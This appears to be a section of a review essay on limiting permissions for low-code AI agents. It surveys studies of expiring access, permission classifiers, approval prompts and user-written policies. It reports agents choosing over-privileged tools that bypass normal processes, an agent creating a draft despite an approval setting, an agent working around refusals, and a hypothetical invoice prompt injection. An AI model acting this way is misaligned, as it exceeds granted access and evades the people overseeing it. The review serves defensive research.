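### Access that expires

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege* proposes a way to limit how long access lasts. The agent normally holds very few permissions and temporarily receives more when a task requires them, within an outer limit set by its owner. These extra permissions expire automatically and draw on a budget that refills over time. They use more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a combination of permissions that the organisation has forbidden.

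One such combination is close to Willison's three conditions: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for sending data out or changing something. If the agent has reached a share φ of a forbidden combination, the price of further access is multiplied by

1 / (1 − φ).

With one of the three properties, the multiplier is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price.

An agent can still use what it has read after its access expires, so the proposal counts every kind of access the agent has had since its session began. Maya's invoice agent reads both documents from outsiders and confidential prices. Under this rule, it could not get permission to send mail in the same session, and the organisation would have to decide whether saving a draft also counts as a channel. The proposal is still a design, with no results showing how well it works.

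An agent can also do harm without exceeding any of these limits. If the agent followed hidden text in an invoice, it might tell the accounting firm that Maya had approved a bill she was disputing. It would have read the right folder and written to the right firm, so only Maya or the accountants could catch the error.

### Models that pick the more powerful tool

If a creator leaves extra tools connected, the model may use them when it doesn't need to. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more power than it required. In this test, which *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites, 6 of the 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

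Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the scenarios in October. Their paper, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), describes one in full. In it, a user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three tools make the change through the normal HR process, with its checks and notifications. The other three bypass that process, for example by writing directly to the database.

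Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool before it had tried all three narrower ones. The rate of such choices ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, to under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

The test was also harder than ordinary use, because the narrower tools returned temporary errors. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 of the 544 tasks. It did so in 13 more after one narrower tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed. The 30% figure is therefore a rate for agents whose tools are failing, not for ordinary use. Low-code agents do face such failures, though, because connections expire and services go down.

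Models can also overreach even when no errors occur. *FORTIS* (2026), another test with no attacker, found that when a request covered several items, models tended to pick a tool with access to everything, although they could have used a narrow tool several times.

Yang and colleagues also tested remedies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help, and one small model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7% after such training. Telling models to use the least powerful tool helped somewhat, but less once tools started failing. Training specifically on least privilege cut Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%, but a salesperson can't do that kind of training in an agent builder.

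Parkinson and colleagues labelled each tool with its level of power and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. On most of the eight models, however, the labels mainly delayed over-privileged choices until the model had tried every narrower tool once. Labels worked better with an instruction to use the least privilege. In the best case, the share of tasks a model completed without using any over-privileged tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

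Both studies used simulated tools and older models, so current rates may be lower. But a creator can remove a tool without knowing the current rate. If the invoice agent has no tool for searching the whole document store, it will simply fail when the folder tool returns an error.

### Choosing permissions for each task

Maya can choose the invoice agent's tools in advance because it does the same job every day. A general assistant gets a different task each time, so a fixed set of permissions that covers every task would allow more than most of them need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026), Noyan tested whether software could choose the permissions from a description of the task.

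Noyan used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of 15 such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. Each permission counted for 1, 2 or 3 points, with more points for riskier ones, and all 15 added up to 31. Noyan trained a fairly small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the permissions, then tested this classifier on the other 100.

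| Permissions the agent receives | Average points it holds | Risk points removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Those its department may use | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Those the classifier predicts | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Those that pass both checks | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |
| The same, minus forbidden combinations | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% figure overstates the benefit, partly because it measures the reduction from an agent that holds every permission in the company. A low-code agent with its creator's account starts closer to the second row, because an employee normally has only her department's access. Measured from the second row, the classifier removed 78.3% of the points. The measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed as a reduction, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

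Still, the classifier left the average task with 4.85 points, of which only about half a point was for permissions the task didn't need.

But 23 of the 100 tasks lacked a permission they needed, and would have failed or required someone to step in. Before running the experiment, Noyan decided that the system would be fit for use if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and its precision was at least 0.90, which roughly means that tasks needed at least nine in ten of the permissions it granted. No version met both conditions. In a comparison of the two classifiers alone, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave 42% of them a permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small classifier.

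One of Noyan's variations supports the way Maya limits her invoice agent. When Noyan replaced the classifier's decision about outside email with a fixed list, the share of tasks that fell short dropped from 21% to 18%, and precision improved. Noyan presents this only as a proof of concept.

All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment doesn't show what happens under attack. The classifier reads a description of the task, and Noyan acknowledges that it would grant too much access if an attacker had tampered with that description. This would be a serious weakness in an agent that starts when an email arrives, because a stranger might write part of the description.

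### Asking someone to approve

Microsoft (2026) points out in its July guidance on least privilege for agents that agents carry out chains of actions across systems without a person explicitly approving each step. Approval prompts let a person review an action before the agent takes it, but they protect the company only if that person notices when something is wrong.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended either to ask the user for permission very often or to let a language model review actions, with little way for the user to see or control what the model approved. The two approaches could also overlap. When the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and its explanation afterwards was that it had inferred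 permission from the request. A draft would do little harm in the invoice example, but a creator could not have relied on that setting to hold every action for approval. Michael and Roesner tested the agents in May and June 2026, and the companies may have changed them since.

According to Michael and Roesner, only one of the 21 research proposals considers malicious users in a setting with several users or agents. This gap matters more for shared agents. Most of this work assumes that the person who approves an action is also the person whose data is at risk. That assumption fails when Ben approves a change that an agent makes through Maya's account.

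*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports on how software practitioners handle permission prompts, mostly from coding agents, based on interviews with 18 people and a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that after he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals.

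They also say they are more careful with some requests than others, with 76.6% reporting that they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain more privileges. This is a reason for agents to ask rarely. If the invoice agent asked Maya before reading each file, she would probably be clicking without looking by the time it asked about a draft.

These answers may not carry over to people who aren't developers. Practitioners can often read a command and see what it would do, and some run agents in isolated environments or keep backups that make mistakes reversible. An HR officer may have neither the skill nor the safeguards. But a permission prompt for emailing a named person is easier to understand than many of the commands a coding agent runs. Non-developers may also have different attitudes to access. In the survey, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent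 access to email or other personal information, which many office agents are built to use.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. The rate at which people approve requests they should refuse would be more useful.

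### People outside the software industry

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied this question with 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven, including reading private messages and buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

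One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group first decided whether the assistant could always, only after asking, or never take each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

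People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, in a session of about 11 minutes. Some of the actions they approved were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most of them allowed. But 12 of the 34 people in this group also let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

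The group that set its own rules did worse, blocking 39.6%. After adjustment, the gap between this group and the people who judged every action was 20.1 percentage points. The 14.5-point gap between the rule-setting group and the group with model review was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan later added some participants to the rule-setting group without random assignment, but excluding them gave a similar result.

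Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. When the prompts came, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions, more than the other groups did. The reason is unclear. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already taken precautions, but the study can't establish this.

### Whether employees can set permissions well

A sceptic of low-code agents could take Yan's results as evidence that ordinary employees can't write good permission policies. The clearest support comes from the rules about private information. "Never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it, and 23 chose "ask". Participants also reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements, so they would have had little reason to change their rules.

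But Yan's participants had to set four broad rules before they knew what the assistant would do, and "ask" is a sensible answer to a vague question. Maya's job is easier in that she knows her agent handles invoices and where they are. It is harder in another way, because colleagues may use an agent she builds and she has to anticipate what they will ask for.

One reply to the sceptic is to give creators narrow templates. An invoice template could ask Maya which folder holds the invoices and which firm receives the emails, then fix everything else. She would supply facts from her own work and wouldn't have to decide what counts as "private information" in general. Yan suggests that rules about a particular recipient, amount or purpose might be easier to settle in advance, but didn't test them. Yan also suggests that software could detect when someone keeps approving messages to the same person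 and propose a rule allowing them. Salerno and colleagues give a reason for caution, since repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline. Templates also work only for jobs that somebody anticipated, so a creator with an unusual task would still have to set the limits herself.

The platform could instead work out the permissions, so that creators wouldn't have to understand scopes. Noyan's classifier can remove most of the excess permissions, but it may leave about a fifth of tasks without all the permissions they need. A creator would often discover the shortage while testing her agent, and might then fix it by granting far too much. It is harder to notice when the platform allows too much, because the agent would work without showing an error message. Yan built a separate classifier that sorts tools by their consequences, and simulated using it to enforce a "never" rule for each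 type of action. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

Administrator limits don't depend on the creator's judgement. For instance, an administrator could use a connector policy to stop every agent in a department from deleting files. But she has to allow whatever any task in the department might need, so agents keep many permissions. In Noyan's experiment, department limits alone removed only 27.9% of the risk points.

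Stricter limits can block ordinary work. Noyan also tried banning risky pairs of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and making web requests, without using the classifier. This blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three departments. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the pair, but the department had both, so the rule removed one. Noyan suggests enforcing such bans while the agent runs, when the system can detect whether the agent tries to use both permissions, but hasn't tested this.

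The three replies could work together, since each relies on a different person's knowledge. For the invoice agent, an administrator could approve the accounting firm's domain and leave the tool for sending mail switched off. Maya could then specify her folder in a template, and the platform could generate a token for reading files and saving drafts. She would make only one or two choices, about things she knows better than anyone in IT. None of these studies tested this combination or any low-code agent that colleagues share.

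The limits would probably last only if the administrator handled exceptions quickly. Suppose the company hires a second accounting firm, and Maya has to ask the administrator to add another domain. If that takes weeks rather than an afternoon, Maya has the same reason to connect her own account that led low-code vendors to let creators lend their credentials.
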